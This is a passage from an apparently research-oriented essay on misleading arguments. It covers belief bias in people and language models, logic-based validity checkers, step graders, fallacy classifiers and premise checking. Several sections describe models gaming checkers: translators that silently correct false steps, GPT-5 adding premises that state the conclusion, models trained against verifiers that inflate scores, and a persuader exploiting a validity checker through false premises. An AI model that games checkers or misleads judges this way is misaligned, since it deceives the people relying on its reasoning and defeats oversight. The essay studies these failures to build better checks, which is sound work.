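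The test works only if it covers all the omitted evidence at once. In the original example, adding back one unfavourable trial lowers the probability from 84% to 73%, so the drug still probably works. Someone who added back each of the seven omitted trials separately would conclude that none of them mattered, but adding back two together lowers the probability to 57%, and adding back three lowers it to 40%.

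Critics can abuse the test by being selective themselves. In the version where seven trials were favourable, a critic who mentioned only the three unfavourable ones would move the judge from 84% to 40%, although the full record supports 86%. An omission that looks damning may therefore prove harmless once the judge has seen the rest of the evidence.

The "verdict" has to include how confident the arguer claims to be. If the omitted evidence would lower the probability from 84% to 57%, "this drug probably works" would still be barely justified, but "this drug very probably works" would not. Some cases will be borderline because reasonable judges can start from different expectations or require different levels of proof. The drug example is not borderline, since hardly any standard of proof would treat 84% and 4% alike.

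To apply the test, someone has to know what the arguer left out or have a tool that can search for it. The test also doesn't help a reader who has jumped to a conclusion from true posts about an unverified rumour, because there may be no omitted evidence to restore. That reader has to notice that the posts never established the claim, which is harder when the claim is easy to believe.

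## How believable conclusions distort judgements of validity

People are more likely to call an argument valid when they already believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. This matters for misleading arguments because a bad inference makes an argument less persuasive only if the judge notices it, and a judge who agrees with the conclusion may not check the reasoning.

### Four kinds of syllogism

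A syllogism is an argument in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories, such as cigarettes, addictive things and cheap things. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students valid and invalid syllogisms, half of them with believable conclusions and half with unbelievable ones. The four about cigarettes went roughly like this:

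| Premises | Valid conclusion | Invalid conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are cheap, and some addictive things are cheap | Some addictive things are not cigarettes (believable) | Some cigarettes are not addictive (unbelievable) |
| No addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap | Some cigarettes are not addictive (unbelievable) | Some addictive things are not cigarettes (believable) |

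In the second row, nothing addictive is cheap, so the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive, which means some cigarettes are not addictive. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because under these premises every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette.

Most of the students read the premises in a passage of about 80 words, written like a newspaper article. Evans and colleagues told them to assume that everything in it was true, and to answer yes only if the conclusion had to follow. The table gives the percentage of conclusions the students accepted in three experiments, and three effects calculated from those percentages.

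| | First (24 students) | Second (64 students) | Third (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Effect of logic | 19 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| Effect of belief | 65 | 38.5 | 49.5 |
| Interaction | -38 | -29 | -23 |

In the first experiment, students accepted 92% of arguments with believable conclusions, whether the argument was valid or not. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones. The effect of logic is the average acceptance of valid arguments minus that of invalid ones, (92 + 46)/2 - (92 + 8)/2, or 19 points. The effect of belief is the average acceptance of believable conclusions minus that of unbelievable ones, (92 + 92)/2 - (46 + 8)/2, or 65 points. The interaction is the effect of validity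 for believable conclusions minus its effect for unbelievable ones, (92 - 92) - (46 - 8), or -38 points. It is negative because validity mattered less when the conclusion was believable.

Belief had a larger effect than logic in all three experiments, though only slightly larger in the second. In that experiment, one group saw the premises without a passage and another did not have to explain its answers, but both showed much the same pattern. For the third, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that the conclusion must follow from the stated information alone. The interaction between belief and logic then fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067), but the students still accepted two-thirds of the fallacies with believable conclusions.

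In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions of invalid arguments 92% of the time and unbelievable conclusions of valid arguments 46% of the time. The premises can't explain this difference, because both kinds of argument have the same ones, as in the second row of the cigarette table. Students may still have balked at the premises, since a valid argument for a false conclusion needs a false premise, and unbelievable conclusions therefore tend to come with odd premises such as "No addictive things are cheap".

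### Why believable fallacies get through

Evans and colleagues considered several explanations for the interaction. In the simplest, which later researchers called selective scrutiny, people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree.

Their own evidence counts against this explanation. Some students thought aloud as they worked, and many began with the conclusion. If selective scrutiny fully explained the results, these students should have gone back to the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They did so on 31% of problems with unbelievable conclusions and 27% of those with believable ones, a difference far too small to explain the results. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* reports how long people spent inspecting each part of a problem. These times support a model in which people process logic and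 belief in parallel and need extra time when the two conflict.

Another explanation is that people misunderstand what "follows" means. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this misinterpreted necessity in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The premises about cheap cigarettes don't prove that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but they don't rule it out either. Someone who finds the conclusion compatible with the premises, and knows that it is true, may say that it follows.

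According to the theory of mental models, associated with the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, people judge an argument by imagining a situation in which the premises are true and checking whether the conclusion is true in it. For the cigarette premises, they might imagine some cheap, harmless cigarettes and some expensive, addictive whisky. In that situation some addictive things are not cigarettes, so the conclusion looks right. To discover the fallacy, they have to imagine a second situation, in which the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes. The theory holds that people look for such a counterexample mainly when they find the conclusion hard to believe. Valid arguments have no counterexamples to find, so belief should have the most effect on judgements of invalid arguments.

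All three explanations imply that people are better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion is unbelievable. For about 25 years, most researchers took the interaction as evidence of this.

### Ability and willingness

In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that this was a measurement error. They used signal detection theory, which psychologists also apply to perception and memory. It assumes that each argument seems more or less strong to the person judging it. Valid arguments seem stronger on average than invalid ones, but the two kinds overlap in apparent strength, so the judge picks a cut-off and calls every argument above it valid. How well the judge can tell valid arguments from invalid ones depends on the distance between the two averages, while willingness to say "valid" depends on the cut-off.

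A made-up case shows how a change in willingness to accept arguments can look like a change in ability to tell valid ones from invalid ones. Suppose the apparent strength of arguments follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for invalid arguments and on 1 for valid ones. A judge who doubts the conclusion sets the cut-off at 1 and accepts 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones, a gap of 34 points. For a believable conclusion, the same judge lowers the cut-off to -1 and accepts 98% and 84%, a gap of 14 points. The interaction is -20 points, although the judge's ability hasn't changed. The gap shrinks only because acceptance of valid arguments can't rise above 100%.

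Dube, Rotello and Heit asked people how confident they were in each answer, which let them estimate people's willingness to say "valid" separately from their ability to tell which arguments were valid. They concluded that believable conclusions increased that willingness without reducing the ability.

Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011. As people become more willing to say "valid", they accept more valid arguments and more invalid ones. Signal detection theory predicts a curve when these two acceptance rates are plotted against each other, while a rival model, in which people either detect an argument's status or guess, predicts a straight line. Dube and his co-authors had found a curve, but Klauer and Kellen argued that the line is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they did in most earlier experiments. The rival model also fitted the older data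 better. On their reading, the 2010 data were consistent with misinterpreted necessity, and belief affects more than people's willingness to say "valid".

Kellen and Dube later worked together on *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas et al., 2018), which pooled 22 studies with 993 participants, who had rated their confidence on a six-point scale. The analysis allowed for differences between people and between forms of syllogism. It estimated the distance between valid and invalid arguments at 0.62 standard deviations for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, which is practically no difference.

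Participants varied around that average. In one of the studies, 182 of them also had scores on a three-question test of cognitive reflection. Those who got at least one question right told valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusion was unbelievable (1.38) than when it was believable (0.91). Those who got none right did poorly with both kinds (0.49 and 0.55). So the older theories may describe people who reason carefully but not people in general. *The neural correlates of belief bias* cites similar findings, in which belief affected accuracy among people of higher cognitive ability, with complex syllogisms and with no time limit.

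The 1983 results don't fit the simple version of the willingness account either. Applying the signal detection formula to the percentages from the third experiment gives 0.90 for believable conclusions and 1.63 for unbelievable ones, and the first two experiments also show a large difference. But Trippas and colleagues explain that pooling different people's answers can distort this measure, so their analysis deserves more weight.

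Another way to remove the effect of a general willingness to say "valid" is to show people two syllogisms and ask which one is valid. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reports no belief bias when people saw both syllogisms at once. When they could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones. Belief seems able to change how well people reason, but only under some conditions.

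Even where people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones stays the same, it isn't clear how belief affects their judgements. Trippas and colleagues point out that people may lower their cut-off for calling an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, or believable arguments may seem stronger to them. Experiments of this design produce the same results either way.

If belief impairs a judge's reasoning, the judge needs more time or some training in logic. If it only makes the judge more lenient, a warning to be strict about believable conclusions might help more. This difference matters to anyone trying to help the judge, but much less to someone trying to mislead the judge, who cares only how often an argument succeeds.

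### Believable and unbelievable premises

Psychologists have studied the believability of conclusions much more than that of premises. Thompson (1996), in *Reasoning from False Premises*, noted that little empirical work had examined whether the believability of the premises affects the acceptability of an argument. *A Curious Belief-Bias Effect* proposes that people instructed to reason logically should find it easier to accept a false conclusion from clearly false premises than from fairly believable ones, because obvious falsehoods help them set aside what they know about the world.

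If that is right, it applies more to logic exercises than to persuasion. Someone who reads that all mammals can fly, and then that whales can fly, may agree that the conclusion follows without believing either claim. A misleading arguer needs readers to believe the premises, or at least not to question them.

Readers often fail to question a false statement even when they know better. In the best-known example, published in 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists now call this the Moses illusion. The wrong name has to be close to the right one, and few people would be fooled if the question named Richard Nixon instead.

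The question draws attention to the number of animals and takes Moses for granted. An argument can likewise mention a false premise in passing while directing the reader's attention elsewhere. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models also went along with falsehoods more often when a request presupposed them. But the people who answered "two" were not weighing an argument, and nobody was trying to persuade them. The illusion is good evidence that people can know a fact and still miss a contradiction of it, but it doesn't show how often judges miss false premises when they are on their guard.

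### Belief bias in language models

Language models also confuse validity with truth, particularly when they have to answer immediately. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. The table shows the percentage of arguments that two Qwen models called valid, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures to allow comparison with the students in the third experiment.

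| Judge | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Evans and colleagues) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, answering at once | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, answering at once | 97 | 61 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 95 | 93 | 1 | 0 |

The comparison is rough because the students and the models judged different syllogisms. The students' most common error was to accept a believable fallacy, while the models' most common error, when they answered at once, was to reject a valid argument because its conclusion was false. Qwen3-14B rejected 39% of such valid arguments but accepted only 9% of believable fallacies. If used to judge short syllogisms, it would be more likely to reject a valid argument than to accept a fallacy.

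Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias by how much more accurate a model is when belief and logic agree than when they conflict. Letting the models reason step by step reduced the gap from 35 percentage points to about 10 for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 to less than 2 for Qwen3-14B.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. A model's internal activity at any moment can be written as a long list of numbers. They took the difference between the average list for arguments that a model called valid and the average list for those it called invalid. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that separates "valid" from "invalid". They found another direction for statements that the model called true or false.

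In the two Qwen models, the similarity between the validity direction and the true-or-false direction ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had almost nothing in common with the directions for two other distinctions, including the one between harmful and harmless requests. Adding the true-or-false direction to a model's activity while it judged an argument could also reverse its verdict on validity, so the similarity is not just a geometric coincidence. Models whose two directions were more similar generally showed more bias.

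Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the overlap comes from training data. Most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises, so a model sees few examples of valid reasoning from false premises. Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the bias but did not make the two directions significantly less similar, which suggests that models still confuse validity with believability when they answer without reasoning step by step.

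*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and scored every answer against both whether the conclusion followed and whether it was believable. On average, the models judged validity 10.8 percentage points more accurately when validity and believability agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was below 2 points for the four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, but 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model.

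The larger differences are hard to interpret because half of the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues labelled the conclusions of these syllogisms unbelievable. Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions were therefore much more common than valid arguments with believable ones. A model that called every argument invalid would be right on 64 of the 82 items where validity and the believability label agreed, and on 20 of the 78 where they conflicted. It would appear to have a belief bias of 52 percentage points, even though believability had no effect on its answers.

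This explains the most surprising result, a difference of 28 points for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem before answering. It accepted only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. Accepting arguments at those rates however believable their conclusions were would have produced a difference of about 30 points, so the result is no evidence of belief bias. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, called most arguments valid. Its difference was -14 points, but that leniency alone would have produced about -25, so it probably did favour believable conclusions.

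Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the best models struggle to judge plausibility, because the models' answers matched the believability labels only about 52% of the time. But the researchers asked the models only whether the conclusion followed. A model that judged validity perfectly would match 82 of the 160 believability labels, or 51%.

The Japanese benchmark *BIS Reasoning 1.0* has a similar weakness, because all of its arguments are valid. Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,000 syllogisms with conclusions that contradict common beliefs, and asked models whether each conclusion followed. GPT-5-mini said yes to 99.7% of them, GPT-4o to 79.5%, and Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, to 7.2%. A model that always said yes would score 100%. The benchmark can show that a model rejects valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but not whether it accepts invalid arguments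 with believable conclusions.

Nguyen and colleagues provide a good comparison of the same model with more and less reasoning. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% at medium reasoning effort and 69.2% at minimum. They also reworded 100 items that GPT-4o had got wrong and asked it again. It got 87 right when told to think step by step and 3 when the question was worded casually.

Reasoning models show hardly any belief bias on short syllogisms when they have room to reason, but the bias can return when they don't. All the models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may do better even with little room to reason. Syllogisms are also an easy case, because the model is asked to judge validity, the premises are stated, and there is a definite answer. A model judging a long argument about a drug has to decide for itself whether to check the inference.

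### What a valid inference is worth to a misleading arguer

The students' acceptance rates suggest that a bad inference is less likely to make people reject an argument when its conclusion is believable. Across the three experiments, making the argument valid raised acceptance by 0 to 24 points when the conclusion was believable and by 38 to 49 points when it was unbelievable.

An arguer whose false conclusion already sounds plausible therefore gains little from valid reasoning. A judge who believes the conclusion may also miss false premises, having less reason to check them, although these experiments didn't test that. Belief bias gives no reason to expect misleading arguments with plausible conclusions to fail mainly in their premises.

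A judge is more likely to reject a fallacy when the false conclusion is hard to believe. This gives the arguer a reason to make the inference valid, and a valid argument for a false conclusion must have a false premise. If models learn from which arguments succeed, they might learn to rely on false premises when they defend surprising claims, and to use either false premises or fallacies when they defend plausible ones. Researchers could test this by asking people how believable each conclusion is before they read the argument, and then counting false premises and fallacies separately for plausible and surprising conclusions.

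The students rejected between 38% and 54% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, even though they had been asked to take the premises as true. Outside the laboratory, rejecting such an argument is often sensible. If a conclusion follows from the premises and we have good reason to think it false, we have equally good reason to think that at least one premise is false. A judge can therefore use their beliefs to detect a false premise that they can't look up. But if those beliefs are wrong, the judge can end up rejecting a true premise.

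Evans and colleagues told students to assume the premises, so their experiments can't measure how well people detect false ones. Students weren't supposed to object, for example, that some addictive things are inexpensive. Most of the later experiments have the same limitation, as do the tests of language models, where the only question is whether the conclusion follows. Danry and colleagues let readers doubt the explanations they saw, and found that validity had only a small effect on belief in false headlines. Experiments about unfamiliar fiction have a different limitation, because judges who know nothing about a story have few beliefs about it that could mislead them.

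## What validity checkers catch and miss

A logical solver works only with symbols, so it is immune to belief bias and returns the same verdict on an argument whether or not the conclusion is believable. But the argument must first be translated into symbols, and in practice a language model does this. Other checkers skip this translation and have a model grade each step of the reasoning or label the whole argument as sound or fallacious.

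### Translating arguments into logic

In a logic-based checker such as VeriCoT, a language model translates an argument's premises and conclusion into formulas, usually in first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" or "some" things of a kind. Researchers call this translation autoformalisation, and *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) lists fallacy detection among its uses. A solver then checks whether the premises could be true while the conclusion is false.

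The solver is the reliable half of a validity checker. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, 2025) describes a solver for syllogisms that can prove a conclusion exactly when it follows from the premises. It reports a conclusion as invalid only after trying every possible derivation. Solvers for richer logics can run out of time before reaching an answer, but they rarely give a wrong one.

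Translation is much less reliable. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) cites difficulties including ambiguous references, negation and unstated background knowledge. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives an example of a small slip that matters, in which a translator writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, and a solver treats them as two unrelated words. A translator can also drop an "all" or invent a premise.

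Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report how often the reasoning passed and how often the answer was right when it did. From those figures we can calculate how often the checker passed reasoning that led to right and to wrong answers:

| Questions | All reasoning that passed | Passed when the answer was right | Passed when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
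| Logic puzzles | 45% | 56% | 11% |
| Biomedical research | 25% | 26% | 21% |
| Tax law | 15% | 17% | 10% |

A pass is good evidence that the answer is right on the puzzles, where the text supplies all the facts and rules, but almost no evidence on the biomedical questions. Pass rates for right answers were low partly because a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. But the most common failure was a step for which the checker could find no adequate support, and ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated. When Feng and colleagues stopped the checker from supplying missing premises, it passed only 0.6% to 3.3% of the reasoning. A logic-based checker that adds no premises is therefore close to useless outside formal puzzles, but adding premises can make the checker pass arguments that should fail.

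### The drug arguments in a logic-based checker

Of the three arguments about the drug that three out of ten trials favoured, the one about safety tests becomes "For every x, if x is effective, x passes safety tests; this drug passes; therefore this drug is effective." The solver looks for a counterexample and quickly finds a world with a single drug that passes the tests but doesn't work. In that world both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

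The argument that the drug very probably works because all ten trials favoured it needs an unstated rule, such as "Any drug that ten out of ten trials favour very probably works." If the translator treats "very probably works" as a single property, the conclusion follows. The argument then passes the validity check even though seven of the trials did not favour the drug, because the procedure doesn't include checking the trial records.

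The three-trial argument passes in the same way, with the added rule "Any drug that three separate trials favour probably works." Here the rule is at least a clue to the problem, because it is plausible only if the drug's other trials don't count against it.

The safety-test argument can also pass if the translator adds the premise "Any drug that passes safety tests is effective." The conclusion then follows from that premise and the drug's test result. If the checker reports only "valid", the judge sees a favorable result for an argument the adviser never made. A translator trying to be charitable could easily make this addition, replacing a bad inference with a false premise.

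The remedy is to show the judge every added premise, marked as an addition, so that the judge can check it against the records. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the language model that reviews VeriCoT's list rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable, but rated about a fifth of them as unnecessary for the step they were meant to support.

A list of added premises doesn't help if the translator changes a premise the adviser stated. Suppose it turns "Effective drugs pass safety tests" into "Drugs that pass safety tests are effective." The safety-test argument then becomes valid even though no premise was added. Catching this requires comparing each formula with the sentence it came from. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) contains a checklist for a model making this comparison, which covers reversed implications, misplaced negations, wrong quantifiers and altered numbers.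 The model must copy out the original sentence before judging the formula, and must ignore whether the conclusion follows.

### Translators that correct mistakes

Translators do make bad arguments valid. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent correction and presents a way to detect it without human translations for comparison. The researchers had GPT-5.2 slightly change each of 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions to make it false. Eight systems translated the original and altered steps into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Another program then tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had almost certainly changed the meaning.

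In one case, the step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and reached 51 instead of the correct 45. The translator, Kimina, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premises could not all be true. In standard logic, anything can be proved from such premises, including the wrong number. When the text contained the correct number, Kimina had properly allowed x to be any real number.

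All four specialised translators often corrected mistakes silently. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but on the three harder sets of problems it was also the most likely to correct false ones. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected mistakes much less often.

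*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports similar behaviour on logic problems written in ordinary language. In one set-up, a model translated the problem and then, in a separate stage, had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 added premises anyway in 107 of 909 attempts. Of the 105 additions analysed, 59 stated the conclusion itself. A program could detect these additions by comparing the two stages.

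DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises, but some of its initial translations were wrong. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Answering yes requires another premise, that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated both sentences into the same formula, so the proof was trivial and there was no added premise to list. The answer happened to be right, and a language model that reviewed the translation missed the error.

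### Models that grade each step

A step grader receives a question and a solution divided into steps, and returns a score or a yes-or-no verdict for each step. It needs no translation and can use what the model learned about the subject in training. Unlike a pure validity checker, it can mark a step wrong for a false statement as well as for a bad inference. But it can't check whether a drug trial took place if the trial is missing from the model's training data.

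Most tests of step graders use mathematics. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,860 steps from three then-leading models' solutions to recent competition problems, then tested 29 graders. They scored graders on individual steps by averaging their accuracy on correct steps and their accuracy on incorrect ones, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5% on this measure, and GPT-4.1 scored only 56.2%. When GPT-5 had to find the first mistake in a solution or report that there was none, it scored 70.6%.

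The weaker graders failed by approving nearly everything. One solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro presented an equation as true in general but proved it for only a single value, and a grader from ByteDance accepted the step. Specialised graders called process reward models also did badly, with a leading one scoring 78.3 out of 100 at finding errors on an older, easier benchmark and 37.3 on this one. Pandit and colleagues point out that such models estimate whether a step could lead to the right final answer rather than whether the step is justified.

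Raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from 61 to 75 on a stricter version of the step score. Taking a majority vote among quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made little difference. All these graders are more than a year old, and current models are probably better. But experts could settle whether a step in these problems was correct without collecting data, which isn't true of arguments about drugs.

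### Fallacy classifiers

A fallacy classifier labels an argument as fallacious or not, sometimes with the type of fallacy. These classifiers often flag good arguments as fallacious, whereas step graders tend to accept flawed steps.

In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a paper from the student workshop at the ACL conference, Singh (2026) tested fallacy detection on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half of them sound. A small classifier trained on news comments wrongly flagged 96 of the 150 sound arguments (64%) as fallacious. It seemed to react to expressions such as "therefore" and "experts say".

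To correct this, Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of arguments that differed as little as possible, one sound and one fallacious. In one pair, a man hasn't eaten for 12 hours. One argument concludes that he is probably hungry, and the other that he must be a terrible guitar player. Adding these pairs to the training data cut the false alarms to 40 of 150, or 26.7%, and raised the share of fallacies caught from 84% to 95%. About 60% of the sound test arguments contained misleading trigger words by design, so the false alarm rate on ordinary text could be lower.

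The remaining false alarms included legitimate concerns about who had funded research, which the classifier mistook for personal attacks. Pointing out that a drug's manufacturer paid for the three favourable trials helps the judge, but the classifier might flag this objection and pass the original argument.

Larger models were very sensitive to the wording of the request. When Singh asked "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?", Llama 3.1 8B flagged 54% of the sound arguments and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74%. When Singh instead told them to classify each argument as valid or as a fallacy, the rates fell to 9% and 19%. Singh suspects that the models flag assertive reasoning to be safe. The plain question might also have implied that there was a fallacy.

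Newer models can be harsh too. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto et al., 2026) asked people and models to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. People gave the sound comments an average of 3.84, compared with 3.59 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.38 from GPT-5.2 and 2.85 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three models rated fallacious comments lower than sound ones, but the gap was only about 0.7 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude. The models had one clear advantage over people, which was that labels saying a human wrote a comment hardly affected their ratings. People rated fallacious comments at 3.35 with such a label and 2.40 with no label.

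Naming the type of fallacy is harder still. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 32B, given only the task instructions, averaged 0.29 out of 1 on a group of tasks that included spotting personal attacks and choosing among 13 types of fallacy.

Nahar and colleagues describe fallacy detection as a task that requires no outside facts. This is true of the safety-test argument but not of the hungry-man argument. Both versions of the hungry-man argument have the same form, and a logical solver would reject both unless somebody added a premise. Telling the good version from the bad one requires knowing what happens to people who don't eat. Fallacy classifiers therefore rely on some background knowledge, but they don't look anything up. Singh's improved classifier correctly accepts an argument for going to the gym that cites multiple studies showing that exercise is good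 for the heart, but it would have no way to detect that the studies were invented.

### Detection rates when most misleading arguments are valid

How much a validity checker helps depends on how many misleading arguments have invalid inferences. Suppose that of 100 misleading arguments, 80 are valid in form and 20 are not. This split is an assumption, since no published count gives the real one. If a checker flags 90% of invalid arguments and 5% of valid ones, it flags 18 of the 20 invalid arguments and 4 of the 80 valid ones, and misses the other 78 misleading arguments.

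Now suppose that developers train the model against this checker, and the split changes to 95 valid and 5 invalid. The checker flags 4.5 of the invalid arguments and 4.75 of the valid ones, or about 9 out of 100. Its accuracy on each kind of argument is unchanged, but it flags less than half as many misleading arguments as before. In general, if q is the share of misleading arguments that are invalid, the checker flags a share of 0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.85q.

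If honest arguments are all valid in form, the checker flags 5% of them. Before training, a misleading argument is 22/5, or 4.4, times as likely to be flagged as an honest one, so a flag multiplies the odds that an argument is misleading by 4.4. After training, a flag multiplies those odds by only about 1.9. A pass multiplies them by 78/95, or 0.82, before training and by 0.96 after, which is too small a change in either case for a judge to take a pass as a sign of honesty.

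### Whether training produces such a shift

Nobody seems to have trained a model against a validity checker and counted its false premises and bad inferences before and after. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained small models to explain, by citing features such as the user's role, why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The rules were simple enough for a program to compute exactly which features mattered, so the researchers could compare each checker's score with the true quality of the explanations.

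One checker rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to determine the decision. This is very close to testing validity, which means that the decision follows from the reasons given. During training, this checker's score rose to 0.940 out of 1, while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The models had learned to cite more and more features. One explanation listed eight when three determined the decision, and the checker did not penalize the five irrelevant ones. Training with the exact score instead raised true quality to 0.871 on average.

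The damage appeared in all ten repetitions, but its size varied, and in three it could have been due to chance. The extra features were irrelevant rather than false, so this is only indirect evidence for a shift towards false premises. The result does show that a model can improve its score through something a sufficiency test doesn't measure. A persuasive model could exploit a validity checker in the same way, by writing whatever premise makes the conclusion follow.

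Training against step graders can have a similar effect. In *VeriGate* (2026), a model trained on a step grader's scores quickly learned to score well, but its final answers hardly improved. Feng and colleagues saw a much milder effect when they trained a small model to prefer reasoning that VeriCoT passed. The pass rate rose by about 4 percentage points on both biomedical questions and logic puzzles, while accuracy changed by less than 1 point.

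Some evidence points the other way. Arunkumar and colleagues found no harm from several imperfect checkers, including a language model judge, because these still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Kim and colleagues tried to provoke cheating by telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 which answer to prove and hinting that a literal translation might not be enough. When one model did both the translation and the proof in a single pass, it usually reported failure if the assigned answer was wrong. But neither model had been trained against the checker, and the danger comes from that training. It is therefore plausible that the number of invalid arguments would fall, but the size of the drop, from 20 to 5, is a guess.

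### Why checking works better in mathematics

Mathematicians agree on their axioms, and a proof may use only those axioms and theorems already proved from them, so a checked proof leaves no premises to check separately. If Lean accepts a proof that adds no axioms of its own, the formal statement is a theorem, regardless of who or what wrote the proof or how misleading the accompanying explanation is.

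The drug arguments have no such foundation, because no axiom can establish the results of a trial. A proof from "All ten trials favoured this drug" shows only what would follow if that were true. Lean's users also share a library that defines terms such as "real number", but, as Kim and colleagues point out, a translator working with ordinary language has to invent its own predicates and axioms for each problem. Nothing outside the argument defines "effective" or "favourable".

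In mathematics, the remaining question is whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. For a single important theorem, experts can read the statement closely, and they may need to read only a few lines even if the proof is very long. This is harder when a checker translates every step of a model's reasoning. The 1,179 solutions behind FaithformBench contained about 11 checkable steps each, and each translation could have turned a false step into a true one.

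## Checking premises and looking for omissions

A premise checker compares an argument's claims with outside evidence, such as trial records. It can catch an invented trial that a validity checker would pass, but only if it finds the right evidence and reads it correctly.

### From an argument to a list of verdicts

Suppose an adviser writes, "All ten trials favoured this drug, and two of them were in children, so it very probably works." The checker, usually a language model with a search tool, starts by splitting the text into separate claims, such as one about the results and one about the children. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that a model judging a compound claim all at once may let strong evidence for two parts outweigh a contradiction of the third. CREDENCE then takes the majority verdict on the parts, so a claim with two true parts and one false part could still be judged true. A premise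 checker should report the verdict on each part separately.

Splitting can also produce claims that nobody can check. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that an older splitter, designed for biographies, often produced such claims from general text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence on splitting as mixed, because splitting improves accuracy but also adds noise.

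Next, the checker selects the claims that matter. CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks for fact-checking researchers, also begins by detecting claims worth checking, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026). A sensible test for a misleading argument is to delete a claim and see whether the conclusion still has support. Deleting the claim about children weakens the drug argument only slightly, but its conclusion has no support without the claim about the ten results. This step fails when the argument depends on an unstated premise.

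The checker then retrieves evidence and compares it with each claim. The system in *Stick to What You Know* fetches the five most relevant Wikipedia pages and uses a language model to judge whether they support the claim. Wikipedia may be enough to check a film's release date, but the results of a medical trial are more likely to be in a clinical trial registry.

Finally, the checker should report each claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled. *Stick to What You Know* uses only "supported" and "not supported", so a false claim and a claim without evidence get the same label. The difference matters for an invented trial, because the checker will find no record of it. The missing record is strong evidence that the trial never happened if the checker searched a register that has to list every trial, but almost no evidence if it read only five Wikipedia pages.

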